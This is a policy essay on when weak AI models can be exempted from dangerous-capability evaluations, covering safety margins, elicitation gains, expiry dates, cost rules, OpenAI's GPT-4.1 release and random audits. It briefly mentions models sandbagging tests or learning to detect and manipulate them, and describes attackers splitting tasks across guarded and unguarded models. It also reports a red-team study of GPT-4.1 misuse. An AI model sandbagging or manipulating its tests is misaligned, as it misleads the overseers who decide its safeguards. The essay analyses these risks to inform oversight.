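Expert judgment can draw on knowledge that no data set contains, such as what a new training method is likely to do. But the result depends heavily on how the regulator combines the estimates. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a class of models is hazardous. Two say 1 in 10,000, two say 1 in 1,000 and one says 1 in 20. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 1,150 because it gives less weight to the one high estimate. The ordinary average suits an exemption better, since the worried expert may know something the others don't. The regulator should at least ask the experts for their reasons before combining their estimates.

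Refusing the exemption avoids all these assumptions but requires a full evaluation each time. That is reasonable for a small class of unusual models with potentially catastrophic uses, but wasteful for hundreds of ordinary chatbots. For the chatbots, a regulator could accept the heavier-tailed estimate and have experts look for reasons a particular model might be unusual. Unlike the other methods, refusal also adds to the data, because each unusual model is evaluated. If enough members of a class turn out to be harmless, the regulator can make that class eligible for the exemption again.

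## Safety margins and expiry dates

An exemption rests on tests from one moment, but people may use the model for years and keep learning how to get more out of it. After a while, the model may no longer qualify for the exemption, even if its weights haven't changed. A safety margin allows for such gains in advance, and an expiry date limits the period the margin has to cover.

### How an exempt model becomes more capable

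Some of the easiest gains come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) quotes a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2 percent with a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some tasks. A regulator who exempts a model because it is a version behind may therefore be relying on a difference smaller than the one elicitation can make.

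Fine-tuning can add a skill for a small fraction of the original training cost, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A model may also have underperformed during its test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which would make underperformance harder to rule out.

The best recent measurements concern inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens per task than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

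| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
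| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little, probably because their usual budgets are already large, but HealthBench scores also rose little even though its usual budget is tiny. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models. In cybersecurity, all ten models that attempted a set of 71 tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so a determined user could achieve larger gains.

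The study counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. That suits cyberattacks but overstates the gain from repeated attempts for someone who can't recognize a right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models got feedback and 9.3 when they didn't.

An evaluator can use the slope of such a curve to judge how far to trust a low score. McFadyen and colleagues convert the gain from the last doubling of the budget to a rate per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 4.0 to 4.6 percent in the last doubling, the rate is 0.6 / log₁₀(2), or about 2 points. If that trend continued, a user with a hundred times the budget would gain another 4 points. A low score is much better evidence for an exemption when the curve has gone flat than when it is still rising. In a simulated attack on a company network, the curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest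 of five models, went flat at a low level, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability.

The two oldest models also leveled off sooner than the others on FrontierMath. Weak models may therefore need a smaller allowance for inference compute than strong ones. But a small model of late 2026 may resemble the strong models in this study more than the weak ones.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many kinds of improvement by how much more training compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one. In one example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each math problem and a trained checker picked one. This system outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the checker was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase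 in training compute.

Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more than 20. The fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, however, and warn that the researchers whose results they used may have chosen benchmarks that favored their methods. Many gains were also narrow. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that several enhancements together are worth much less than the product of their separate factors. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers build many of these techniques into their models before release.

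### Building a margin

Suppose that models become hazardous at 150 on a capability index and that the next test is six months away. The margin has three parts, with invented figures:

1. Measurement error. The model would have scored a little higher or lower on a different set of questions. The error averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points.
2. The elicitation gap today. Skilled users can already get more out of the model than the testers did. Earlier models gained 5 points on average when specialists worked on them, with a standard deviation of 3.
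3. Progress before the next test. New tools and methods add half a point a month, which makes 3 points in six months, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

If each part follows a bell curve, its 95 percent allowance is the expected gain plus 1.645 standard deviations. That gives 3.3 points for measurement error, 9.9 for the elicitation gap and 5.5 for progress. The regulator can add these allowances or treat the uncertainties as independent errors:

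```
adding the allowances     3.3 + 9.9 + 5.5                          =  18.7
independent errors        (0 + 5 + 3) + 1.645 × √(2² + 3² + 1.5²)  =  14.4
```

The second margin is smaller because the three parts are unlikely to turn out badly all at once, but the expected gains of 5 and 3 points still count in full. Taking the square root of the sum of the three squared allowances gives only 11.8, because it treats those 8 points of expected gain as random variation that might cancel out. A margin of 11.8 would be too small about one time in six instead of one in twenty.

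Adding is right when the parts rise and fall together, or when the regulator knows a worst case for each part but not how likely it is. Treating the parts as independent is right when they have separate causes. Measurement error does have a separate cause. The other two parts probably rise and fall together, since a model that responds unusually well to today's tools is likely to respond well to next year's. The regulator should therefore add their standard deviations first and only then combine the sum with the measurement error:

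```
8 + 1.645 × √(2² + (3 + 1.5)²)  =  16.1
```

The exemption threshold is then about 134. If the index measures general ability and the danger is in biology, the margin should also include the allowance for uneven skills, which was 20 points in the earlier example.

The elicitation gap is the hardest of the three parts to estimate. Published research is a poor guide because researchers often test old models with simple methods. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit of 4,766 papers that found a median gap of 10.85 index points between what researchers tested and the frontier at the time of the evaluation. A better source would be the developer's own records of how much its earlier models improved after their first tests.

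### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) published the size of its safety margin, which is rare. Anthropic used the margin to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards, but an exemption involves the same calculation. The company aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a concern. It also committed to testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. According to Davidson and colleagues, one way it made the tests cautious was to count a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time.

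In the worst case, a model stays just below the warning level in one test and then grows fourfold before the next. Now suppose that later enhancements are worth another factor of 5, the low end of what Davidson and colleagues found for most techniques:

```
buffer left after fourfold growth     6 / 4       =  1.5
growth with later enhancements        4 × 5       =  20
overshoot past the level of concern   20 / 6      =  3.3
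```

The sixfold buffer could absorb the fourfold growth or the fivefold enhancement, but not both, since together they multiply to a factor of 20. The factor of 1.5 left after the growth was already meant to let training continue while staff ran the tests. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so this calculation uses the cautious method. Treating the two as independent errors would give a combined factor of 8.4, which is still more than 6, and would be a mistake because the fourfold rise in compute is planned.

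Whether enhancements add to the fourfold rise in effective compute depends on how effective compute is defined. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Gains from the company's own fine-tuning improvements therefore counted toward the fourfold rise, and a fivefold gain would have triggered a test by itself. The policy also judged a model by what it could do after further enhancement with the best techniques known at the time, provided this cost less than 1 percent as much as training the model. Multiplying by 5 for either kind of improvement would count it twice.

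The definition doesn't mention tools, prompts or scaffolds. Anthropic's suggested way of tracking effective compute, which was to measure how well the model predicts text, would miss most of what they add. Nor could any test include a technique that somebody invented afterwards. The three-monthly tests were there to catch such improvements, so the buffer only had to cover three months' worth. If new techniques are worth a factor of 5 per year and arrive steadily, the calculation becomes

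```
tests every three months    4 × 5^(1/4)  =  6.0
tests every six months      4 × 5^(1/2)  =  8.9
```

On that assumption, the buffer is just large enough for the three-month schedule. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous levels might call for a larger buffer or a test at every doubling of effective compute. Testing at every doubling would have left a factor of 3 in the buffer, enough for about eight months of the assumed progress.

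Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the sixfold figure. The changelog in the 2026 version explains that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The 2024 policy instead required testers to match the effort that attackers would probably make, and to estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. It also replaced the three-month limit with six months of accumulated improvements, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It measured those improvements in calendar time because Anthropic had no better metric. Together, the fourfold trigger and the six-month limit amounted to an exemption with an expiry date. The 2026 rewrite replaced both with regular risk reports.

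Anthropic was right that the sixfold figure had little evidence behind it. But outsiders could check a published number against new measurements, which they can't do with an informal estimate. A regulator would do better to publish a provisional margin and revise it as the evidence improves.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

If the threshold is tied to the best model, as it reportedly is in the US framework, it rises as models improve while the hazard level stays fixed, which uses up the safety margin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that continues, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's compute will exceed the compute of today's largest model in about 20 months. That model would then be exempt, even though its users would have had 20 months to find better tools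 for it.

A moving threshold is attractive because it keeps the workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that about 15 models a year will come within a factor of 10 of the largest model's training compute. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, and one of 10^26 FLOP would cover between 45 and 148. The number of models above either fixed threshold grows faster every year.

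Automated tests are affordable even with that growth. Running PaperBench once on each of 306 models, at $9,500 per run, would cost $2.9 million. Giving each model its own $1.9 million laboratory trial would cost about $580 million. A regulator could therefore use a fixed threshold to decide which models need automated tests of dangerous capabilities, and a moving threshold to decide which of those models get the few available places in human trials. Models without a trial would still have automated test results, and a worrying result could move one up the list for a trial.

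The fixed threshold should be a level of ability, because training compute is an increasingly poor measure of ability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts.

A fixed threshold can still be changed for a good reason. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model to drop to a lower safety level if defenses improved or dangerous information became more widely available from other sources. It did not allow this merely because other companies' models had become just as dangerous, since that could start a race to the bottom. Likewise, better screening of DNA orders might justify a higher exemption threshold in biology, but a more capable frontier model would not.

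### When an exemption should end

The figures used to build the margin also give an expiry date. If progress and its uncertainty keep growing at the same rate, the margin needed after t months is

```
5 + 0.5t + 1.645 × √(2² + (3 + 0.25t)²)
```

The exemption lasts until this margin equals the model's distance from the hazard threshold of 150.

| Model's score | Distance from the hazard threshold | How long the exemption lasts |
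|---|---|---|
| 140 | 10 | No exemption, because the margin is already 10.9 on the first day |
| 134 | 16 | About 6 months |
| 130 | 20 | About 10 months |
| 125 | 25 | About 16 months |
| 118 | 32 | About 24 months |

A single six-month term would be lenient for models near the threshold and needlessly strict for the weakest ones. The longer terms assume steady progress, which is doubtful over two years, so a regulator might cap every exemption at one year. An expiry date has little effect on open-weight models, so their margin should cover the whole period people are likely to use them. For five years, the formula gives a margin of 65 points, which would limit the exemption to models that score 85 or less.

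Progress can also come in jumps. To catch them without retesting every exempt model, a regulator could rerun the screening test on a few of the models every three months, using the newest tools. If those models had gained 6 points when the margin allowed for 3, every exemption would expire sooner. The retest needs the newest tools because last year's would probably produce last year's score. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 set out when to evaluate models, but two of those nine, Magic's and Naver's, don't address elicitation.

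The EU's rules are a poor guide to when a modified model needs a new decision. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The FAQ adds that the guidelines are not legally binding. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the original model posed systemic risk and the modification is large enough, the company takes on the full duties for such models, according to Slaughter and May, another law firm.

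For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute uses 10^23, about one thirty-third of the limit, yet Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements using that share were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute. If regulators count each modification separately, four companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30 percent of the original compute, and more than double the total without any of them becoming a provider. The limit is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it would let an exemption remain valid after almost any fine-tuning.

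However, the compute limit in the guidelines is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An exemption rule could check for such changes directly by requiring a new screening test after any fine-tuning, and a full evaluation if the score has risen by more than the allowed margin or if the new training data are specialized in a dangerous field.

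According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines always treat later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. An exemption for "the model" could therefore last through years of upgrades. It should instead cover one version, with the tools and inference budget that the testers used, and lapse when the developer offers users much more of either.

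A developer should have to repeat the screening test with current tools before its exemption expires, or else start a full evaluation. If the new test shows that a model already in use is more capable than anyone thought, withdrawing it immediately could disrupt many customers, and that prospect would discourage developers from testing thoroughly. The EU Code gives a developer six months when a reference model loses its status. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a faster response for a released model whose capabilities turned out to have been poorly elicited. The company would stop deploying the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and, in an emergency, add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

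## Whether weak systems can justifiably be exempted

Margins and expiry dates make an exemption safer, but a regulator still has to decide whether to grant one at all. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Severe harm requires a minimum level of capability.
2. A cheap measure predicts that capability with a known error.
3. The safety margin covers the error.
4. Full evaluations have real costs.
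5. For a model below the threshold, the harm that a full evaluation would avert is worth less, on average, than those costs.

If all five premises are true, a regulator should exempt models below the threshold, because the time and money would do more good elsewhere. The argument depends most on the fifth premise. The first three are reasons to think the remaining risk is small, so if one of them is flawed, the risk is higher but the argument may still hold. This argument does not support exemptions on other grounds, such as the one the White House reportedly gave open-weight models.

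### Harms that need little capability

The first premise is hard to deny for weapons and cyberattacks. Making a pathogen requires solving a series of difficult practical problems, and a model that gets them wrong is no help. To increase the risk, a model also has to add to what people can already do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that repeats textbook knowledge with mistakes is very unlikely to add to such a risk.

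Other harms depend on how a model behaves or how many people use it. Suppose a chatbot harms one user in 100,000 by encouraging a dangerous delusion. With 1,000 users it will probably harm nobody, but with 100 million users and the same capability it will harm about 1,000. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a Canadian AI company, adds that risk depends on a model's training data, its safety training and the setting in which people use it.

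This is a good reason to narrow the exemption, but not to abolish it. A low general score can justify skipping tests of weapons skills, but not tests for bias, manipulation or unintended conduct, which need their own trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, suggests using a model's impact as the trigger where the concern is large-scale disruption. Its example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. However, a developer learns how many users a model has only after release, and the developer of an open model may never find out. A threshold based on user numbers can therefore add duties after release, but it can't replace testing before release.

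Manipulation is a hard case. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because the risk didn't meet the company's criteria for severe harm. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about its legal duties, the company lists harmful manipulation as a risk but argues that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for a service the company runs itself, since an influence campaign shows up in patterns of use that a benchmark can't reproduce. Monitoring doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers, because the developer can't see how those models are used.

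The first premise is also about each model on its own, but an attacker can combine several. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each of four models succeeds at a different step 90 percent of the time and at each of the other three 10 percent of the time.

```
one model attempts all four steps      0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1  =  0.09%
each model takes its best step         0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9  =  66%
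```

A test of the whole attack would make all four models look harmless, so the regulator should test each skill separately and refuse an exemption to any model that beats every available model at a dangerous step. A model that isn't the best at any relevant skill usually adds little to a group.

Safeguards on strong models create an exception, because an attacker could combine a strong, well-guarded model with a weak, unguarded one. The strong model might help with difficult steps that look innocent but refuse an easy step that is openly harmful, which the attacker could then do with the weak model. Improving the strong model's safeguards would avert more of this harm than fully evaluating the weak model, which would avert little because the attacker could use one of many older models instead.

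### Whether the error is known

The second premise is attractive because hazardous knowledge correlates closely with general ability, which developers already measure since customers want the scores. Using those scores for an exemption takes almost no extra effort.

The claim that the error is known is doubtful. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, cites an earlier review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had largely stopped separating the best models. The second finding matters less for exemptions, since a benchmark that can't rank the top five models may still show that another model is far behind. But the missing error estimates matter a great deal, especially since few weak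 models have had a full evaluation to compare with their general scores, and some may be outliers.

An exemption can save money even if a developer has to test a model to show that it qualifies, because the screening test can cost less than the full evaluation. A $2,000 screening test that spares nine models in ten a $100,000 evaluation is clearly worthwhile. Exempting models from all testing is not justified, however, because training compute is the only one of the usual measures that requires no test, and low compute is poor evidence that a model is safe.

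OpenAI similarly uses low scores on automated tests to help rule out that a model has reached a new capability threshold, though it doesn't treat high scores as proof that a model has reached one. Yet the company also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Ruling out a capability based on low scores therefore requires a safety margin for what the testers missed.

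### Errors that developers cause

A margin can cover honest errors. The estimates behind it may be rough, but an expiry date limits the damage if they are wrong.

Developers who aim for the threshold create a different kind of error. Ulurmak and Kurban apply Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. In 2024, Cohere warned that compute thresholds could lead developers to game the number instead of reducing the risk. A developer can game a test score simply by running the test ten times and reporting only the lowest result. If the error in the score has a standard deviation of 2 points, this lowers the reported score by about 3 points on average, nearly all of the 3.3 points that the margin in the earlier example allowed for measurement error.

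To stop a developer from choosing a low score to qualify for the exemption, the regulator can require it to name the model version in advance and report every run. Basing the exemption on general ability also helps, because developers want to advertise high scores. The danger comes from methods that lower a model's score without lowering its ability. If a developer qualifies by making the model less capable, the rule has worked, unless users can restore the ability with fine-tuning.

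All of these methods are easier when companies judge for themselves whether they are exempt. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether the rules covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance," in which companies published nothing and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were exempt or had broken the rules. Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies alone set them (−1.43).

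Developers know their models best, and a regulator can't examine every release. These are the usual arguments for letting developers judge whether their own models are exempt, but they only justify letting developers make the first decision. The developer can still publish the score, the test settings and the reason for the exemption, so that others can repeat the test. This works well for benchmark scores but badly for training compute and training data, which outsiders usually can't measure.

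### Who bears the cost

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, makes a forceful case for the fourth premise. It argues that without some initial filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. The largest companies could afford them but many startups could not, and the field would run thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no danger. The article favors a two-stage system in which the regulator uses compute to choose which models to test, then uses the results to decide whether to impose restrictions. If tests of the newest generation found nothing dangerous, the regulator could raise the compute threshold.

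When it appeared in 2024, the article could assume that leading models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine did. Its proposed filter was meant to catch dangerous abilities when they first appeared, presumably in the models with the most compute. The article explicitly set aside what to do once those abilities spread to smaller models. Anthropic now treats its small Haiku 5.5 model as able to help a novice make a known weapon, so this spread has happened in at least one field. The argument therefore still supports exempting small models from tests for hazards that no model yet poses, but not from tests for hazards that small models already pose.

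The burden on startups also depends partly on policy, because governments could protect small companies by paying for the tests or charging fees in proportion to revenue. The tests would still take up the time of scarce specialists, so the fourth premise holds whoever pays.

### The cost rule

The fifth premise amounts to a simple decision rule. A regulator should exempt a model when

```
probability of harm × size of harm × share the test would avert  <  cost of the test
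```

The probability is the chance that releasing the model without the test leads to the harm. The share averted is less than 100 percent because tests miss some hazards, safeguards sometimes fail, and attackers can switch to another model. Suppose a full evaluation costs $100,000, the harm would be $10 billion, and the test would avert half of it:

```
break-even probability  =  $100,000 / ($10 billion × 0.5)  =  2 in 100,000
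```

Testing can't directly establish whether a model is above or below this figure. A model causes harm only if it is hazardous and someone uses it to cause a disaster. If one hazardous model in 100 would lead to a $10 billion loss, the exemption is justified only when fewer than 1 in 500 models below the threshold are hazardous. To show that with 95 percent confidence, a regulator would need to test a random sample of about 1,500 models and find none hazardous, which would cost $150 million. If every hazardous model led to such a loss, the sample would have to be about 150,000 models, and testing them would cost $15 billion, more than the loss itself. Testing one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because clean results only bound its success rate on tasks like the ones tested. A regulator therefore has to rely partly on judgment to estimate the probability of harm.

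Being fairly sure that a model is safe is not enough to justify exempting it. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent confident that the probability of harm is 1 in a million but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is about 10 in 100,000, five times the break-even figure, so the model needs the evaluation. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 in 1,000 case.

The break-even figure of 2 in 100,000 lies between two limits used by the UK's nuclear regulator. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But these limits concern the death of one person, while a loss of $10 billion is equivalent to about 1,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. A safety regulator would probably want a lower probability for so large a loss. It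 could first set a maximum acceptable risk, then use the cost rule only for models below it.

The share of harm that testing averts depends on what else attackers can get. If an equally capable open model is already available, testing the new one might avert only 5 percent of the harm instead of 50, and the break-even probability would rise tenfold to 20 in 100,000. This is the best argument for comparing a model with the frontier, but every developer could point to someone else's model to justify an exemption. OpenAI faces the same problem with safeguards. It may relax them if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stricter than the competitor's. A regulator could attach similar conditions to an exemption based on other available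 models.

The cost of the test can change the result just as much. Suppose $80,000 of the $100,000 pays for preparing the evaluation and $20,000 for running it on one model. Ten models that share the preparation would then cost $28,000 each. Or a $2,000 screening test could select one model in ten for the full evaluation and catch 90 percent of the hazardous ones. But testing can also delay a release, and if a week's delay costs the developer and its customers $1 million, that loss far exceeds the fee.

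| Arrangement | Average cost per model | Share of harm averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation that delays the release | $1,100,000 | 50% | 22 in 100,000 |
| Full evaluation without delay | $100,000 | 50% | 2 in 100,000 |
| Full evaluation shared by ten models | $28,000 | 50% | 0.6 in 100,000 |
| Screening, then full evaluation if needed | $12,000 | 45% | 0.3 in 100,000 |

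Once screening is available, giving every model the full evaluation costs an extra $88,000 per model and averts only another 5 percent of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds about 18 in 100,000. Between 0.3 and 18 in 100,000, screening is the best choice. A good screening test therefore weakens the case for exempting models from all testing but strengthens the case for exempting them from full evaluations.

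### The release of GPT-4.1

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on tests and risks that usually accompanies its major models. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, the company had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models. When CyberScoop asked about its policies, a spokesperson cited two different rules. The Preparedness Framework, updated that month, covers any release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. A 2023 blog post prioritized safety testing only for models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier.

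Only the framework's rule is a sound basis for an exemption, because it depends on whether the model could be dangerous. The blog post's rule would exempt any model that fell just short of the industry's best, no matter how dangerous both were.

Under the framework's rule, OpenAI was probably right about GPT-4.1 and severe harm. Within days of releasing the model, it published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The card reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, found o3 to be below the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. GPT-4.1 is weaker than o3, so it was unlikely to reach that level.

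But the framework also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than the older GPT-4o on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-4.1*, reports that paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80 percent of the time. Improving a model's programming can also make it better at hacking. Whether these gains were unexpected depends on what OpenAI had forecast, and the same advisory group decides unclear cases. Outsiders had no way to check the decision.

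SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and gave GPT-4.1 the same instructions it had used with GPT-4o. CyberScoop reports that in more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The researchers got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it had an interest in finding problems. Although the result doesn't suggest that GPT-4.1 could help with weapons, it does show that a model can be exempt from tests of severe harm and still need tests of how it behaves.

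Such tests were feasible, since OpenAI published some safety results when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT the following month. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was worse than the scores of o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. On jailbreak prompts written by people, GPT-4.1 scored 0.96. Businesses that had already built products on the model could have used both figures in April.

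*GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, a LessWrong post from the time, sensibly concluded that the release added very little risk, given the models already available, but that OpenAI's silence about safety testing set a bad precedent. Even one sentence confirming that the model had passed OpenAI's usual safety tests would have helped. The post also noted that a faster, cheaper model can make some kinds of misuse practical for the first time. OpenAI could reasonably have skipped expensive evaluations of GPT-4.1, but it had no comparable reason to withhold a short account of what it had tested and why that was enough.

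OpenAI later became more cautious in one respect. According to the system card *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated the product, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. This approach requires evidence that an ability is absent, as an exemption should. The Frontier Governance Framework also ties coverage to legal definitions, so it would now cover a model like GPT-4.1 if the EU classed the model as posing systemic risk, whether or not OpenAI considered it a frontier model.

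### Who favors which rule

Using a threshold as a first filter has wide support. Koessler and colleagues favor it, as does Transformer, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute, if regulators use it at all, may work best as an initial filter. In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey, 26 participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold, while three thought compute was enough by itself.

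The survey found a clear division over using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny, with private-sector respondents averaging −0.17 and everyone else 0.79. Companies may know more about compute's flaws as a measure, or they may want less scrutiny. The gap may also reflect a small sample, since every private-sector average the paper reports in this comparison is a multiple of 1/12, which suggests as few as 12 private-sector respondents.

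Cohere prefers other ways of selecting models, or at least thresholds that change over time. As a developer, it has an interest in how strict the rules are. But it wrote in its paper that hardly any existing model was likely to exceed the 2024 thresholds, so it wasn't objecting to requirements it already had to meet.

OpenAI prefers capability triggers, and Koessler and colleagues also favor them for deciding when a developer must add safeguards. These triggers track danger more closely than compute thresholds do. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough. OpenAI has an interest in capability triggers because its version leaves both the tests and the final decision to the company.

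A developer-level trigger depends on the company instead of the model. California's SB 53 uses a revenue-based trigger for some of its requirements. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine whole companies, including their security and the models they use only internally. Such audits would catch risks that no test of a single released model can reveal. Several members of the group work for organizations that evaluate AI systems or insure against their failures and that could gain business from mandatory audits.

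Company size is a poor reason to exempt a model from capability tests. Bommasani and colleagues point out that DeepSeek was small when it built a highly influential model, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also count as small by measures such as headcount. A size threshold could also cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Size is more useful for deciding which companies can afford extensive paperwork.

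METR's template comes closest to light testing for all, since it requires even companies far behind the frontier to run inexpensive benchmarks before skipping the rest of the evaluation. For general-purpose models, the cost rule favors light testing for all, with a capability trigger for the full evaluation. Testing companies would benefit, but this is a minor concern because the benchmarks are cheap. As an incentive, developers that test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be excused from some incident reporting afterwards, an idea that Bommasani and colleagues raise.

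### Random audits of exempt models

Any of these rules can wrongly exempt a model. Random audits, which fully evaluate a sample of the exempt models, can reveal such mistakes. The earlier figure of 59 applies to a large group. If 5 percent of its models are hazardous, 59 audits give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hazardous model. A smaller group requires fewer audits for the same chance, but they cover a larger share of the group.

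| Exempt models | Hazardous models at a 5% rate | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Hundreds | 59 |
| 200 | 10 | 51 |
| 40 | 2 | 31 |

These numbers are correct only if an audit always detects a hazardous model. If audits detect only 70 percent of hazardous models, the large group needs 85 audits instead of 59.

At $100,000 each, 59 audits would cost $5.9 million, compared with $100 million for evaluating all 1,000 exempt models. But the audits would reliably detect a problem only if at least about 5 percent of the exempt models were hazardous, which is 50 in 1,000. In the worked case above, an exemption could be justified only if no more than two were hazardous. Finding no hazardous models in 59 audits therefore doesn't show that the exemption is worth its risk.

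Audits can also deter false claims. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption saves $100,000. If the regulator audits 59 of 1,000 exempt models, a false claim has a 5.9 percent chance of being audited, so the penalty has to exceed about $1.7 million to make cheating unprofitable. If audits detect only 70 percent of hazardous models, that figure rises to about $2.4 million. The penalty should apply to false statements and hidden test results, not to honest mistakes, or developers will have a reason to avoid looking for hazards.

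The regulator can find mistakes sooner by concentrating audits on models just below the threshold. Suppose 40 of the 50 hazardous models are among the 200 exempt models with the highest scores. Auditing 14 of those 200 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hazardous model. Some audits should still be drawn at random from all exempt models, because a specialized model can be dangerous at any general score. The regulator should also choose the auditor, since Brundage and colleagues warn that companies may otherwise shop for a favorable one.

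Timing matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them after release. For those models, the regulator should make the random selection early enough for the audit to be finished before the developer publishes the weights.
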